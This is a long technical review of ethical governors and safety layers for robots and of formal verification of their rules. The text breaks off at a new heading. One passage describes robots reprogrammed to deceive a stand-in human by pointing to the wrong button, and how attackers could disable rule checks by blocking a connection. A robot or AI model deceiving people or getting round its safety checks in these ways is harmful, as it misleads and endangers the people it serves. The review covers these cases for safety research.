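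The governor intercepts any command that involves lethal force. It gathers evidence about the situation, expresses it in logical form and checks it against a list of prohibitions and obligations. If the action would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoes it. If the action passes, the governor also selects how to carry it out, by searching for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

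The demonstration tested the governor's reasoning but not its perception. Arkin's group assumed that a weapon could identify targets accurately, with a known margin of error, and supplied this information in advance.

ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that Dennis and Fisher developed with colleagues, has an ethical layer that mainly chooses among proposed plans. Planning software supplies several emergency plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate, for example by causing a collision or breaking the rules of the air. The layer selects the plan with the least serious violations, using an order of priority that depends on the context. Bremner and colleagues describe the system as entirely hypothetical.

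An ethical layer may either block some or all of the actions the controller proposes, or choose one of them. If every proposed action lets a person come to harm, neither method can prevent it. In the NAO trial, the controller proposed only walking to A and walking to B. If the layer had blocked both, the robot would have stood still while the stand-in human walked into danger.

To satisfy the rule against allowing harm through inaction, the layer needs an action from outside *P*. Adding an obligation to rescue people to the list in a governor like Arkin's would not be enough, because vetoing an action that leaves the obligation unfulfilled does not rescue anyone.

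One solution is to make *P* larger. The e-puck robots' controller proposed every point on its grid, including the points from which the robot could protect someone. Bremner and colleagues think this is impractical in most settings, where the options do not divide neatly into a small grid. Making *P* larger also means changing the controller for ethical reasons, so developers can no longer test the ethical part separately.

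Vanderelst and Winfield put a generator inside the layer to produce blocking points whenever the person was moving. They give the cut-off for "moving" as 5 centimetres per second but the stand-in human's top speed as about 3, so one of these figures is probably wrong. Bremner and colleagues run their planner only if the controller's own proposals all leave the person too close to danger. The planner selects the earliest point on the person's path that the robot can reach in time, then two equally spaced points further along. With only three new candidates, the layer can still respond quickly.

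The planner responds only to danger to people, so it does nothing if the robot alone is at risk. If both objects were dangerous and the person stood safely elsewhere, the layer would have to send the robot towards one of them, because standing still is not among the candidates. This problem did not arise in the trials because object B was always safe.

Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that their planning method does not generalise well. For example, blocking someone's path would not help if that person were about to take the wrong medicine. Bremner and colleagues suggest searching for better plans with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to decide what to try next. This would require a single score of the kind they had abandoned. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest using the predicted harm to guide the generator. If the simulation shows that opening a door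 would hit someone, the generator could propose warning that person first.

Arkin told Robohub that his group had designed its architecture for uses beyond weapons, and mentioned an "intervening Ethical Governor" for health care. Shim and Arkin developed this version for people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Dennis and Fisher explain that the disease often takes away control of the facial muscles. Caregivers then miss non-verbal cues, which can lead to stigma and worse care.

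The health-care governor monitors the two people instead of a robot's planned actions. One part detects cues such as raised voices, and a set of rules then selects a spoken remark or gesture for the robot. It has the same basic architecture as the military governor, but it intervenes only by starting actions, since it has no proposed action to veto.

Before evaluating an action, the layer may also need to have the robot ask a question. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot could ask whether the owner knows the risks and, if so, leave them alone from then on. Simulating the owner's movements would not provide this information, so the layer would have to propose the question as an action.

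### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Bremner and colleagues wrote their decision module as a BDI agent, a program that makes choices by applying explicit rules to its beliefs, desires and intentions. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. A belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "the person is close to danger", and it may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is actively pursuing.

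Each rule has a guard, which is a condition on the current beliefs and goals, and a body, which lists what the program does if the condition holds. In each cycle, the program updates its beliefs from new data, removes goals it has achieved, and runs the first rule on its list whose guard is true.

In the NAO robot, the beliefs include a list of the candidate actions. One of the two main rules says, in effect:

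If the person is close to danger and action *x* is better than every other candidate, the controller adds the belief that *x* is the current task.

The second rule covers a person who is not close to danger, and differs only in how it breaks the final tie. The controller's action level reads the belief about the current task and carries out that task. If every proposed action leaves the person too close to danger, the program adds the belief that it needs new actions. This belief makes the guard of another rule true, and that rule calls the planner. The module has no desires because it compares actions and does not pursue a goal of its own.

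Few roboticists know the specialised languages for BDI programs, and combining two languages on one robot creates more opportunities for error. Bremner and colleagues therefore wrote BDIPython, a library for the widely used language Python.

In this style of programming, each decision is a short chain of reasoning from named statements, so a developer can see that the program rejected walking to B because it had a belief that the person would end up too close to A. That belief may still be wrong, because it comes from the cameras and the simulation.

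### The ethical black box

Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Bremner and colleagues built one into their ethical layer. They argue that recording sensor data and control commands is not enough, because an investigator also needs to see how the program got from the data to its decision.

Their recorder therefore stores the positions of the robots, the candidate actions and the five numbers for each action. It also stores the program's beliefs in every cycle, the rule it ran, the comparison results and the task it sent to the controller. Every entry has a time stamp. Bremner and colleagues took their explanations of the robot's decisions in the trials directly from these logs.

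Such a log would help find the cause of a failed rescue. If the program predicted that the person was heading for B when they were heading for A, the prediction was at fault. If it predicted A correctly but still ranked the robot's errand first, the fault was in the rules or in how the programmers had coded them. If it chose a blocking point soon enough but the robot arrived late, the problem was in the movement or in the estimate of walking speed.

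If none of the planner's three points would have saved the person, the log does not record whether a fourth would have. It also repeats any error in the person's position from the cameras, so investigators would need separate evidence, such as video, to check that position.

For a recorder to help, outsiders must also be able to read its data. Bremner and colleagues note that some partly automated vehicles have data recorders, but that manufacturers had let only their own experts see the data. They think the benefit of outside scrutiny outweighs companies' fears about liability.

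Ordinary users need a simpler explanation than a log. Vanderelst and Winfield's design includes an interpretation module that would turn the evaluation into such an explanation, for example that the robot stopped someone from entering room 221 because it had classified the room as dangerous. They did not build this module for their experiments.

### Newer governors and safety modules

Simulation cannot supply all the evidence needed to apply ethical rules, so Dennis and Fisher proposed dividing the layer into an arbiter, which applies the rules, and several evidential reasoners, each of which assesses one ethical feature of the situation. One reasoner might predict injuries and another might assess who would learn private information. They also include a reasoner for politeness. Their 2018 paper presented this as a design for future work. Cardoso, Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher continued the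 research on governors as BDI agents in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2021).

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, ran a more recent BDI module on a physical robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini that they used to prototype nuclear inspection. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that passes messages between a robot's programs. The module's only rule is to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. This safety rule does not weigh ethical principles, but the module supervises the controller in the same way as a governor that only blocks actions.

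A program reads the robot's laser scanner and adds the belief "too close" if the shortest distance is below 5 centimetres. The BDI agent then sends a stop signal to another program, which normally forwards speed commands unchanged from the navigation software to the wheels. After a stop signal, this program replaces them with commands for zero speed. The agent cannot steer the robot away from the obstacle or choose another route.

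Benjumea and colleagues first tested the robot in a simulated nuclear waste store, where it had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent stopped the robot so often that they adjusted the navigation settings to keep its planned paths away from unsafe areas. They then tested the real robot in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while it was driving. The robot stopped in every case, but they do not say how many there were. They warn that stopping does not always make a robot safe, because it may stop beside a hazard.

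Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use a language model to supervise a simulated robot arm. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on the ETHICS dataset, which contains short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor reads a description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability *p* that it is unsafe. It then calculates a risk score:

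*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

Here *U* is the model's uncertainty (1 minus the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*), and *V* is the variance of these two probabilities. If *R* is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe position.

The governor could make the same decisions without the formula by comparing *p* with a threshold directly. The model sorts descriptions into only two classes, so *U* and *V* both depend on *p* alone, and *R* always rises when *p* rises. For example, a threshold of 0.4 for *R* blocks exactly those tasks for which *p* is at least 0.5. The paper also promises symbolic reasoning about obligations, but the published algorithm only compares *R* with a threshold.

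The model correctly classed about 73 per cent of 2,782 descriptions outside its training data. It classed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third, as acceptable. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, but such a filter should make this mistake much less often, even if that means more false alarms. As training went on, the model also fitted its training examples more closely while its errors on new examples grew, a sign that it had memorised cases instead of learning a general distinction.

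The governor takes only the task description as input, so it would give the same score to "put the knife on the table" whether the table was empty or someone's hand was on it. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut intend the governor to supplement the sensors and controls that prevent collisions, and they leave tests on a real robot to future work.

### The case for a separate layer, and its costs

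Vanderelst and Winfield prefer to put a robot's ethical reasoning in a separate layer for engineering reasons. They accept that developers could instead spread it throughout the controller, and think that living things probably make ethical decisions with the same machinery as other decisions. With a separate layer, developers could use one design on many robots, verify it independently of the controller, and install different versions for different jobs or users. The layer can also check each action just before the robot executes it, and it holds all the data needed to justify a decision or investigate a failure.

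The layer is harder to reuse than it may seem, because its simulation module contains a model of the robot's controller. The rules may work on another robot, but someone has to replace the model. Even on the same robot, the model can stop matching the controller. If developers change the navigation software to keep the robot well clear of furniture, but the model is still based on the shortest path, the layer will predict that the robot arrives sooner than it does. The layer may then select a blocking point that the robot cannot reach in time, even though neither program contains a mistake on its own.

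Whether a layer is fail-safe depends on what happens when it stops working. In Safe-ROS, a program forwards every command to the wheels unless it has received a stop signal. If the BDI agent crashes or loses its connection, it can't send that signal, and the robot keeps driving without supervision. The designers could instead require the agent to keep sending permission, so that a crash would stop the robot. But a brief connection loss would then also stop it, possibly next to a hazard.

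The ethical layer also takes time to run. Bremner and colleagues found by trial that about one decision per second let the NAO react quickly enough without overloading its controller. The robot moved only about 4 centimetres between decisions. An adult at normal walking speed covers more than a metre in that time, more than the half metre apart at which the robots stop for each other. ETHAN saves time by using its ethical reasoning only in exceptional cases. This works only if the robot's normal behaviour is already ethical and some other program recognises the exceptions.

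Software that checks a robot's controller can be coded separately and still rely on the same sensor data. In the Safe-ROS prototype, the BDI agent and the navigation software share a laser scanner and a computer. If the scanner misses a glass door, the navigation software plans a path through it and the agent does not stop the robot. Benjumea and colleagues say that a final version should have its own processor and redundant sensors. A second scanner would still be of limited use for ethical rules, since it could not detect that a patient had withdrawn consent.

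A separate ethical layer seems worthwhile mainly because people can inspect and test it. That benefit is largest when the layer has few rules and a limited connection to the controller. A layer that simulates people and plans rescues can do much more good, but it relies on many more assumptions that someone must check.

### The shell game

Someone who can install different versions of a layer can also install a bad one. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* illustrates this with a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. An imaginary robot called Walter can see through the cups and helps the player choose correctly.

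Vanderelst and Winfield staged a version with two 60-centimetre-tall NAO robots, one of them standing in for a human. Two marked places on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The experimenters told only the ethical robot which button was correct.

The ethical robot had five candidate actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. The layer predicted the stand-in human's choice from its direction of movement and evaluated the five actions. It assumed that the stand-in would go wherever the robot pointed.

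The experimenters ran the game with the ethical evaluation and then with the competitive and aggressive versions described earlier, without changing the rest of the program.

| Version | Stand-in heads for the correct button | Stand-in heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button, and the stand-in changes course |
| Competitive | Robot takes the correct button and blocks the stand-in | Robot takes the correct button, and the stand-in loses |
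| Aggressive | Robot points to the wrong button, and the stand-in changes course | Robot does nothing, and the stand-in loses |

The paper shows three runs for each of the six combinations, and the robot behaved as the table describes in all 18. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". The experiment does not measure how easily a robot could deceive people, because the stand-in human always followed the robot's advice. A real player might soon ignore the advice after following it and losing.

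In their 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield recommended ethical robots, together with laws to prevent misuse. In the 2018 version, which reported the same experiment, they seriously doubted whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance.

The 2018 version warns that a manufacturer might secretly program a robot to exploit its users, much as Volkswagen cheated in its diesel emissions tests. It argues that standards and the fear of a scandal should discourage this. A user or support engineer might also choose harmful settings, by accident or on purpose. The best protection, according to the paper, is to have no adjustable ethical settings, but that would give up some of the flexibility that had earlier been counted as an advantage of a separate layer.

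The paper describes hackers as the most serious risk, because an attacker could change the rules of a whole fleet of cars at once. Encrypting the rules and having the robot verify them with a secure server would help, but a determined attacker might steal the keys. The paper's two versions differ on what should happen if this check fails. The robot would shut down in the 2016 version, but keep running without its ethical rules in the 2018 version. Continuing may be better for a car at speed, but it would let an attacker disable the rules by blocking the connection.

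Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack any robot, but argue that explicit ethics makes the attack easier because a few rules control so much of the robot's behaviour. How far this is true depends on what the layer can do. An attacker who corrupts a module that can only stop the robot, as in Safe-ROS, can make the robot stop needlessly or fail to stop, but cannot use the module to send it after someone. A layer with a planner is more dangerous because it can generate actions aimed at a particular person.

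The added risk also depends on what the robot could do without the layer. An automated car already predicts where pedestrians will go so that it can avoid them, and an attacker who controlled its steering could misuse those predictions even if the car had no ethical rules. A simple delivery robot with no model of people would gain a dangerous ability from an ethical layer. Developers could reduce the danger in both cases with an independent emergency stop that the ethical layer cannot override.

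### Whether to build moral machines at all

The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins raise an objection that applies even if nobody tampers with the robot. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they reject the usual reasons for building machines that reason morally: such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, would earn public trust, would prevent immoral use, could reason better than people, and would help people understand morality. They argue that researchers bear the burden of proof, and that companies should not develop such machines commercially until someone provides a good reason.

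Their objection to the argument from harm is particularly relevant to robots. A machine can work in a morally important situation without having to reason about morality, and preventing it from hurting people is a matter of safety. This fits Safe-ROS well, because the robot stops near obstacles without any concept of ethics. It fits the robot at the hole less well, because safety engineering normally limits the harm a machine causes, whereas this robot has to leave its own task to prevent a harm it did not cause.

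Winfield, the Andersons and five other researchers replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They agreed that the scientific study of such machines is valuable, though not all of them accepted the six reasons as their own. Formosa and Ryan went further in *Making Moral Machines* (2021), arguing that there are strong reasons to continue developing these machines responsibly.

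The two sides disagree more about principle than about practice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins direct their demand at commercial products, while Winfield defends laboratory research and doubts that ethical robots belong in safety-critical work. They disagree mainly about whether experiments like those with the NAO robots are a useful way to study ethics or a first step towards products that nobody has yet justified.

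## Proving that the ethical module follows its rules

Researchers use model checking to show that a robot's program will always follow its rules. The method searches every state of a model of the program, whereas trials can show only that the robot followed its rules on particular occasions. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) proposed applying such proofs to the choices an autonomous system makes and using the results as evidence for certification. They had in mind search and rescue robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft. The method suits an ethical layer that makes a few kinds of choice from a few kinds of input.

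### Model checking on one small property

Suppose a program can either carry on with the robot's errand or block a person's path. It receives two predictions: whether carrying on would leave the person in danger, and whether blocking would. It blocks if carrying on is dangerous and blocking is not. Otherwise it carries on. The program should have this property:

□((carries on ∧ carrying on is dangerous) → blocking is dangerous)

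The formula uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about what always, eventually or never happens over time. The box □ means "always", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". In words, whenever the program carries on although this endangers the person, blocking would have endangered them too. The model checker tries every combination of predictions:

| Carrying on is dangerous | Blocking is dangerous | Program's choice | Property |
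|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | carry on | holds |
| no | yes | carry on | holds |
| yes | no | block | holds |
| yes | yes | carry on | holds |

If a programmer had used the wrong prediction, so that the program blocked only when *blocking* was dangerous, the program would carry on in the third row. The checker would then report that row as a counterexample, and the programmer would know where to look.

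A robot repeats this choice about once a second, and the predictions keep changing, so there are infinitely many possible runs. The checker can still finish because the program has a finite number of states. When the checker reaches a state it has already examined, it goes back and tries a different input.

The other main symbol of LTL is the diamond ◇, which means "eventually". The formula □(danger → ◇block) means that whenever the person is in danger, the robot eventually blocks their path. The formula includes no deadline, so a robot that blocks the path an hour later also satisfies it.

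An "if … then" statement is also true whenever its first half is false. A program that always blocks therefore satisfies the property in the table, because it never carries on. Logicians say the property then holds vacuously. Developers need to check that the first half of a formula can be true.

### What such a proof covers

As with the rule about harm, the proof covers only the choice, not the predictions behind it. It excludes anything the developers treat as an input, even if the input is part of the robot's own code.

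Dennis and Fisher had already proved a property of this kind for ETHAN, their system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, the program never executes a plan that it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it chooses the least unethical one. This property covers only what the program knows, so the program can still choose a plan that is likely to cause a collision if the planning software fails to label it as such.

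Someone also has to decide which properties are worth proving, and Dennis and Fisher describe two broad kinds from their work. Some are sanity checks, for example that safety overrides other concerns or that the program stays within the law. Others check whether the program makes the choice that people consider correct in a particular scenario. Checking a scenario with a fire in the dark would expose the problem with the smart-home program, which followed its ethical principle but refused to turn on the lights.

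### The e-puck program on a grid

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield could not check the e-pucks' own program because it was in Python, and their model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), works on Java programs. The robots also moved around a real arena, with unlimited possible positions. The team therefore rebuilt the consequence engine in Java and tested it in a simulated arena of 5 by 5 squares. They say they produced the whole prototype in less than a week.

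The hole was in the central square. The robot and two people started in a column along one side, with the robot's goal beyond the hole. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The engine predicted that the robot would fall in if its path crossed the hole, and that it would collide with a person if its path crossed that person's square. A person on a square next to the hole counted as about to fall.

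AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the people never fell into the hole, because they sometimes did. In one such situation, a person was about to fall in, but the hole lay directly between them and the robot, so the robot could not reach them in one move without falling in first.

The team then tried a weaker property. They added signals to the simulation that showed when a person was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to them. The signals had no effect on the robot's choices, but the checker could refer to them. For each person, AJPF proved:

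□((in danger ∧ safe path) → □¬fallen)

The symbol ¬ means "not", so if a person is in danger and the robot can safely reach them, they never fall in. This holds for both people, which is surprising because the robot would have to leave one of them at risk if both were in danger at once. But whenever both were in danger in the simulation, the hole was between the robot and the second person. The robot had no safe path to that person, so the property held whether or not they fell in.

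The robot's first move caused this. The robot could not detect that anyone was in danger until they had started to move, so it went to the safe square nearest its goal, which was always the same far corner. From there it could not reach the second person. The engine evaluates only one action at a time, so it cannot predict that a harmless move may leave it with only bad choices later.

### Why the probabilities did not match the trials

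Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability of an outcome. PRISM calculated that the first person never fell into the hole and that the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875. This is 23/32, the sort of fraction that a series of 50 per cent chances produces.

In this model, the robot saves at least one person in every run and both in about 28 per cent of runs, whereas the e-pucks saved at least one in about 58 per cent of their trials and both in 9 per cent. The team attribute the difference mainly to the crude simulation. In a project log, Dennis (2014) listed the assumption that the robot could move any distance in a single step, whereas a real e-puck needs time to travel. The stand-in humans in the trials also moved steadily towards the hole, with only slight differences in starting time and direction, while the simulated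 people moved or stayed at random.

The second person's risk was high because of how the program broke ties. If it had chosen at random among the safe squares equally close to its goal, the results would have been different. PRISM's figure is exact for the model, but it is not a useful estimate of how often a real robot would save someone.

### The engine on its own

The team got a more general result by removing the grid. They gave the engine four abstract actions and let the checker set the outcomes. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That gives 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four.

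AJPF proved that the engine selects an action that lets the human fall only if every other action would too. It also proved that the engine selects an action that lets the robot fall only if every alternative would make the robot fall, make the human fall or involve the human in a collision. These results do not depend on the size of an arena or on how people walk. The same checks would also catch some of the small coding mistakes that Nallur warns about. If someone had swapped the severity numbers for a fall and a collision, the engine would choose to let a person fall rather than bump into them, and the checker would report a counterexample.

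The proof still applies only to the Java version. Bremner and colleagues later wrote that it had been hard to extract an accurate model from Python code in which the ethical part was closely tied to the rest of the program.

### The Python module on the NAO robots

For the NAO robots, the team wanted to verify the code that the robot used. Their library, BDIPython, keeps the ethical rules separate from the rest of the program, in a form that a translator can automatically convert into Java data for AJPF. The translator accepts only restricted Python. For example, the part of a rule that takes effect may not contain loops or "if" statements, and the function that compares two actions must be a series of "if" statements.

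The measurements behind each comparison are inputs. When the module compares two actions for the person's safety, the checker supplies every possible result: the first is safer, the second is safer, or neither is. It does the same for the robot's objective and for the robot's own safety. The final rule, on walking distance or waiting time, has only two possible results because the team assumed that actions never tie on these. Two candidate actions therefore give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 sets of results, and the checker also covers both the case where the person is already close to danger and the case where they are not.

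The team verified the version of the module that applies when a person has given an order. They explain their three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws, as follows. If the module chooses action 1 over action 2, then:

- **First Law:** action 2 is not better for the person's safety.
- **Second Law:** if action 2 is better for carrying out the order, action 1 is better for the person's safety.
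- **Third Law:** if action 2 is better for the robot's safety, action 1 is better for the person's safety or for carrying out the order.

AJPF reported that all three held. The times are for a four-core iMac with 8 GB of memory.

| Property | Two candidate actions | Three candidate actions, with added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| First Law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second Law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
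| Third Law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

Three actions form three pairs, so the number of sets of answers rises from 54 to 54³, or 157,464. The team stopped their first attempt at this case after a week.

Many of these sets could never occur. In some, for instance, action 1 is safer for the person than action 2, action 2 is safer than action 3, and action 3 is safer than action 1. The team therefore added two assumptions. The first is that each measure is transitive, which rules out such circles and leaves 41,154 sets, about a quarter of the total. The second is that the overall ranking is also transitive and that no two actions beat each other. This rules out circles like the one the 0.2-metre rule produced, where each measure was transitive but the combined ranking was not.

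The team also checked that the module eventually chooses some action, because a module that never chose anything would trivially satisfy the other three properties. Without the added assumptions, AJPF quickly found a counterexample in which the ranking forms a circle and the module chooses nothing. With them, it proved the property in about three days.

Bremner and colleagues consider three actions enough because the planner produces three new ones. But the module adds these to the controller's own two proposals, and the trial logs show it comparing five. A short argument on paper shows that the three laws' properties hold for any number of actions. The module chooses an action only if it beats every other action in a direct comparison, and each property concerns only two actions at a time. If the ranking is also transitive and has no ties, one action must come first, so the module always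 has an action to choose.

The computer proof is still useful because the checker works from a translation of the actual code and would find a mistake such as two conditions in the wrong order. It would not find a mistake in the functions that compare distances, because it treats their results as inputs. If the code for these functions had reversed the two actions, as the accepted manuscript's formal definition does, the robot would have preferred actions that put people in more danger. Every proof would still have succeeded, though a single trial would probably have exposed the mistake.

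None of the properties covers the planner, so the proof doesn't show that the module requests new actions when needed. The proof also relies on the team's own account of how BDIPython behaves, since Python has no official formal definition. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a model checker that works directly on Python code.

### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

The added assumptions make the proof practical, but they may not hold on the robot. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the comparisons are transitive if distances behave as they do in ordinary space. Developers can also check such assumptions with a runtime monitor, a program that reports when a stated condition fails while the system is running.

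Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which developers write the assumptions once, in a notation called a trace expression. Software converts the expression into both the environment for the model checker and a monitor for the finished robot. If the monitor detects that an assumption has failed, it can signal that the proof does not cover the robot's current conditions. The team do not report using such a monitor on the NAO.

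A monitor for the NAO could read the results of each comparison and look for circles, which would take very little computing with five actions. It could also compare the person's predicted path with their actual one. The proof doesn't assume that people walk in straight lines, but a rescue depends on them doing so. The monitor can report a departure from the predicted path only after it begins. Developers still have to decide what the robot should do next, because stopping may be the worst response if the person has just turned towards the danger.

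Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe monitors on a robot arm for capturing space debris. The developers wrote 20 requirements, such as choosing a good point to grasp and avoiding collisions. They checked these with proofs and monitors, and tested the system in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors could detect faults that the developers introduced deliberately. The tests also showed that hardware limits interfered with meeting some requirements that had seemed to hold in simulation.

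### Formulas that do not match their explanations

A proof covers only the formula given to the checker, and in the accepted manuscript of the NAO study, two of the three formulas differ from the explanations beside them. To show the differences in simpler notation, let *P*(1, 2) mean that action 1 is better than action 2 for the person's safety. *O*(1, 2) and *R*(1, 2) mean the same for carrying out the order and for the robot's safety, and *C*(1) means that the module has chosen action 1.

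| Property | Formula in the manuscript | Formula that matches the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First Law, (4) | □(*C*(1) → ¬*P*(1, 2)) | □(*C*(1) → ¬*P*(2, 1)) |
| Second Law, (5) | □((*C*(1) ∧ *O*(2, 1)) → *P*(1, 2)) | the same |
| Third Law, (6) | □((*C*(1) ∧ *P*(2, 1)) → (*O*(1, 2) ∨ *R*(1, 2))) | □((*C*(1) ∧ *R*(2, 1)) → (*O*(1, 2) ∨ *P*(1, 2))) |

The symbol ∨ means "or". As printed, formula (4) would forbid the module from choosing an action on the grounds that it is safer for the person, so a correct module would violate the formula in the first rescue.

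Formula (6) has the opposite fault of being too easy to satisfy. It applies only when the module has chosen action 1 although action 2 is better for the person, which a correct module never does. The formula therefore holds vacuously, and a module that ignored the robot's safety would also satisfy it. That module would fail the version in the right-hand column, because it could choose the action more dangerous to the robot when two actions were equally good for the person and for following the order.

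Reversing the meaning of "better" doesn't solve the problem. If *P*(1, 2) meant that action 1 was worse, as the manuscript's formal definition implies, formula (4) would match its explanation, but (5) would not, and (6) would still be wrong. The three formulas also refer to a belief called "current_plan", whereas the module's rules add one called "current_task". Taken literally, all three formulas would hold vacuously, because the module never adds "current_plan".

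These differences do not show that the verification was wrong. The formulas in the right-hand column follow from the way the module chooses, and the manuscript alone is not enough to tell which form AJPF checked. Bremner and colleagues have archived the verification files in the University of Liverpool's data catalogue, where other researchers can look for the answer.

The 2015 paper has a similar problem with brackets. It prints the property about safe paths as □(in danger ∧ safe path) → □¬fallen, so the first "always" covers only the first half. As printed, the formula applies only to a person who is in danger and within reach at every moment of the run. The people start out of danger, so it would be true of any robot. The text makes the intended meaning clear, but a computer would check the formula as printed.

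### Formal methods for robots in 2025 and 2026

Model checking is by far the most common formal method in robotics. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) examined 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found that 130 used it. Another 24 used runtime verification, and 18 used theorem proving, in which software helps construct a mathematical proof instead of searching through states. Runtime verification has grown substantially since 2013. Theorem proving has also become more common in recent years, and the survey suggests that researchers may use it where model checking produces too many states. Theorem proving would suit the NAO module well, because one proof could cover any number of candidate actions.

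Azaiez and colleagues found that 17 per cent of papers combine methods, up from 13 per cent in a survey published in 2019. They also found 31 papers that applied formal methods to a robot with a component such as a neural network. The yearly number is growing but still small, with at most six papers in 2024. Such components matter for ethical layers because they often supply the inputs that the proofs assume to be correct, such as whether a camera image shows a person.

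Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which a robot called BERT 2 handed a table leg to a person, and had to release it only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure were right. The researchers combined formal verification, simulated tests and physical experiments, and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements of the others. A similar approach might have improved the e-puck grid, for example by giving the simulated robot a realistic speed. Farrell and colleagues note that this approach is still difficult to extend beyond narrow tasks.

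Other researchers generate the controller from its specification instead of checking a finished one. In this method, called reactive synthesis, the developer states what the controller may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee. A specification is *realizable* if some controller can keep the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. If the specification is realizable, software generates such a controller.

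A controller can meet its specification and still be useless. For example, a home robot that asks whether a person wants help may be required to act on the answer, under the assumption that the person eventually answers. A controller generated from this specification could interrupt each answer by asking again. The person would never finish answering, so the assumption would be false and the robot would never have to help. Researchers have methods for detecting specifications that allow this.

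Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found a related problem in practice. Their software generates supervisors, programs that choose a robot's next action when the last one succeeds or fails. They compared several ways of specifying how a robot should retry a failed action, using a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that moves objects, and a quadcopter, which they also flew. Some specifications were realizable but produced supervisors that could get stuck in a cycle and never reach their goal. Only one way of writing the retry rules gave working supervisors in all six comparisons, and it did so with both encodings the team used.

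Conner and colleagues therefore added an auditor that checks each generated supervisor before a robot uses it. It looks for deadlocks, violations of the rules on starting and finishing actions, and cycles that keep the supervisor from reaching its goal. If it confirms such a fault, the software does not build the controller. An auditor like this could catch the home robot that keeps repeating its question, if the developers had specified that the goal was to act on the answer.

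## What physical hardware requires

A proof about an ethical module takes the module's inputs as given. On a real robot, sensors must detect people and hazards, a model must predict what the people will do, and a computer must compare the candidate actions in time to act. In the published experiments, equipment outside the robot did much of this work.

### Finding people and hazards

The cameras above the NAO arena tracked reflective beads, so they did not have to recognise the robots themselves. Each robot wore a clip-on helmet fitted with beads, and the two small tables marking destinations A and B had their own bead patterns. The tracking system used the beads to calculate the position and orientation of each robot and table. The e-pucks wore similar "hats" under a commercial motion-capture system, which served as what Winfield and colleagues call a "virtual sensor" for the ethical robot.

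The experimenters also defined the hazards. In the NAO trials they labelled one of the tables as dangerous. In the e-puck trials the hole was a 60-centimetre square defined by coordinates on the unbroken floor of a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena. Winfield and colleagues had programmed the simulated world in advance, so it did not reflect changes in the robot's surroundings. If someone had put a box in the arena, the robot would have used its infrared sensors to steer round it at close range, but the simulation would still have predicted a clear path.

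Outside the laboratory, a robot needs its own cameras or laser scanners, and furniture or other people can block their view. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, consider onboard sensing largely solved in principle, but warn that the software often needs a lot of computing power, which would leave less for the simulation. They also suggest that everyone in the area could broadcast their position. That might work in a factory where staff wear tags, but not in a street. Winfield told Elektor, an electronics magazine, that accurate sensing was one of the hard problems to solve before anyone could build a practical ethical robot.

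Some newer navigation systems do most of the person tracking during training. *HumAIN* (2026) trained its model on recordings of robots that people steered remotely through populated places. Separate software extracted body positions and facing directions from the recorded camera images. A "teacher" model used this information, and a second model learned to reproduce the teacher's results.

This approach suits an ordinary robot better than it suits one with a Bristol-style ethical layer. A model that goes straight from images to a path for the robot need not output people's positions, and without them the layer could not apply a rule about a person's distance from danger. *HumAIN* compares its model with an older design that predicts people's paths before planning the robot's, and an ethical layer needs those predictions.

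Hazards may be harder to recognise than people, because the same object can be dangerous to one person and harmless to another. A flight of stairs is much more dangerous to a toddler than to most adults. In the NAO arena, a dangerous table was equally dangerous to everyone.

### Predicting what people will do

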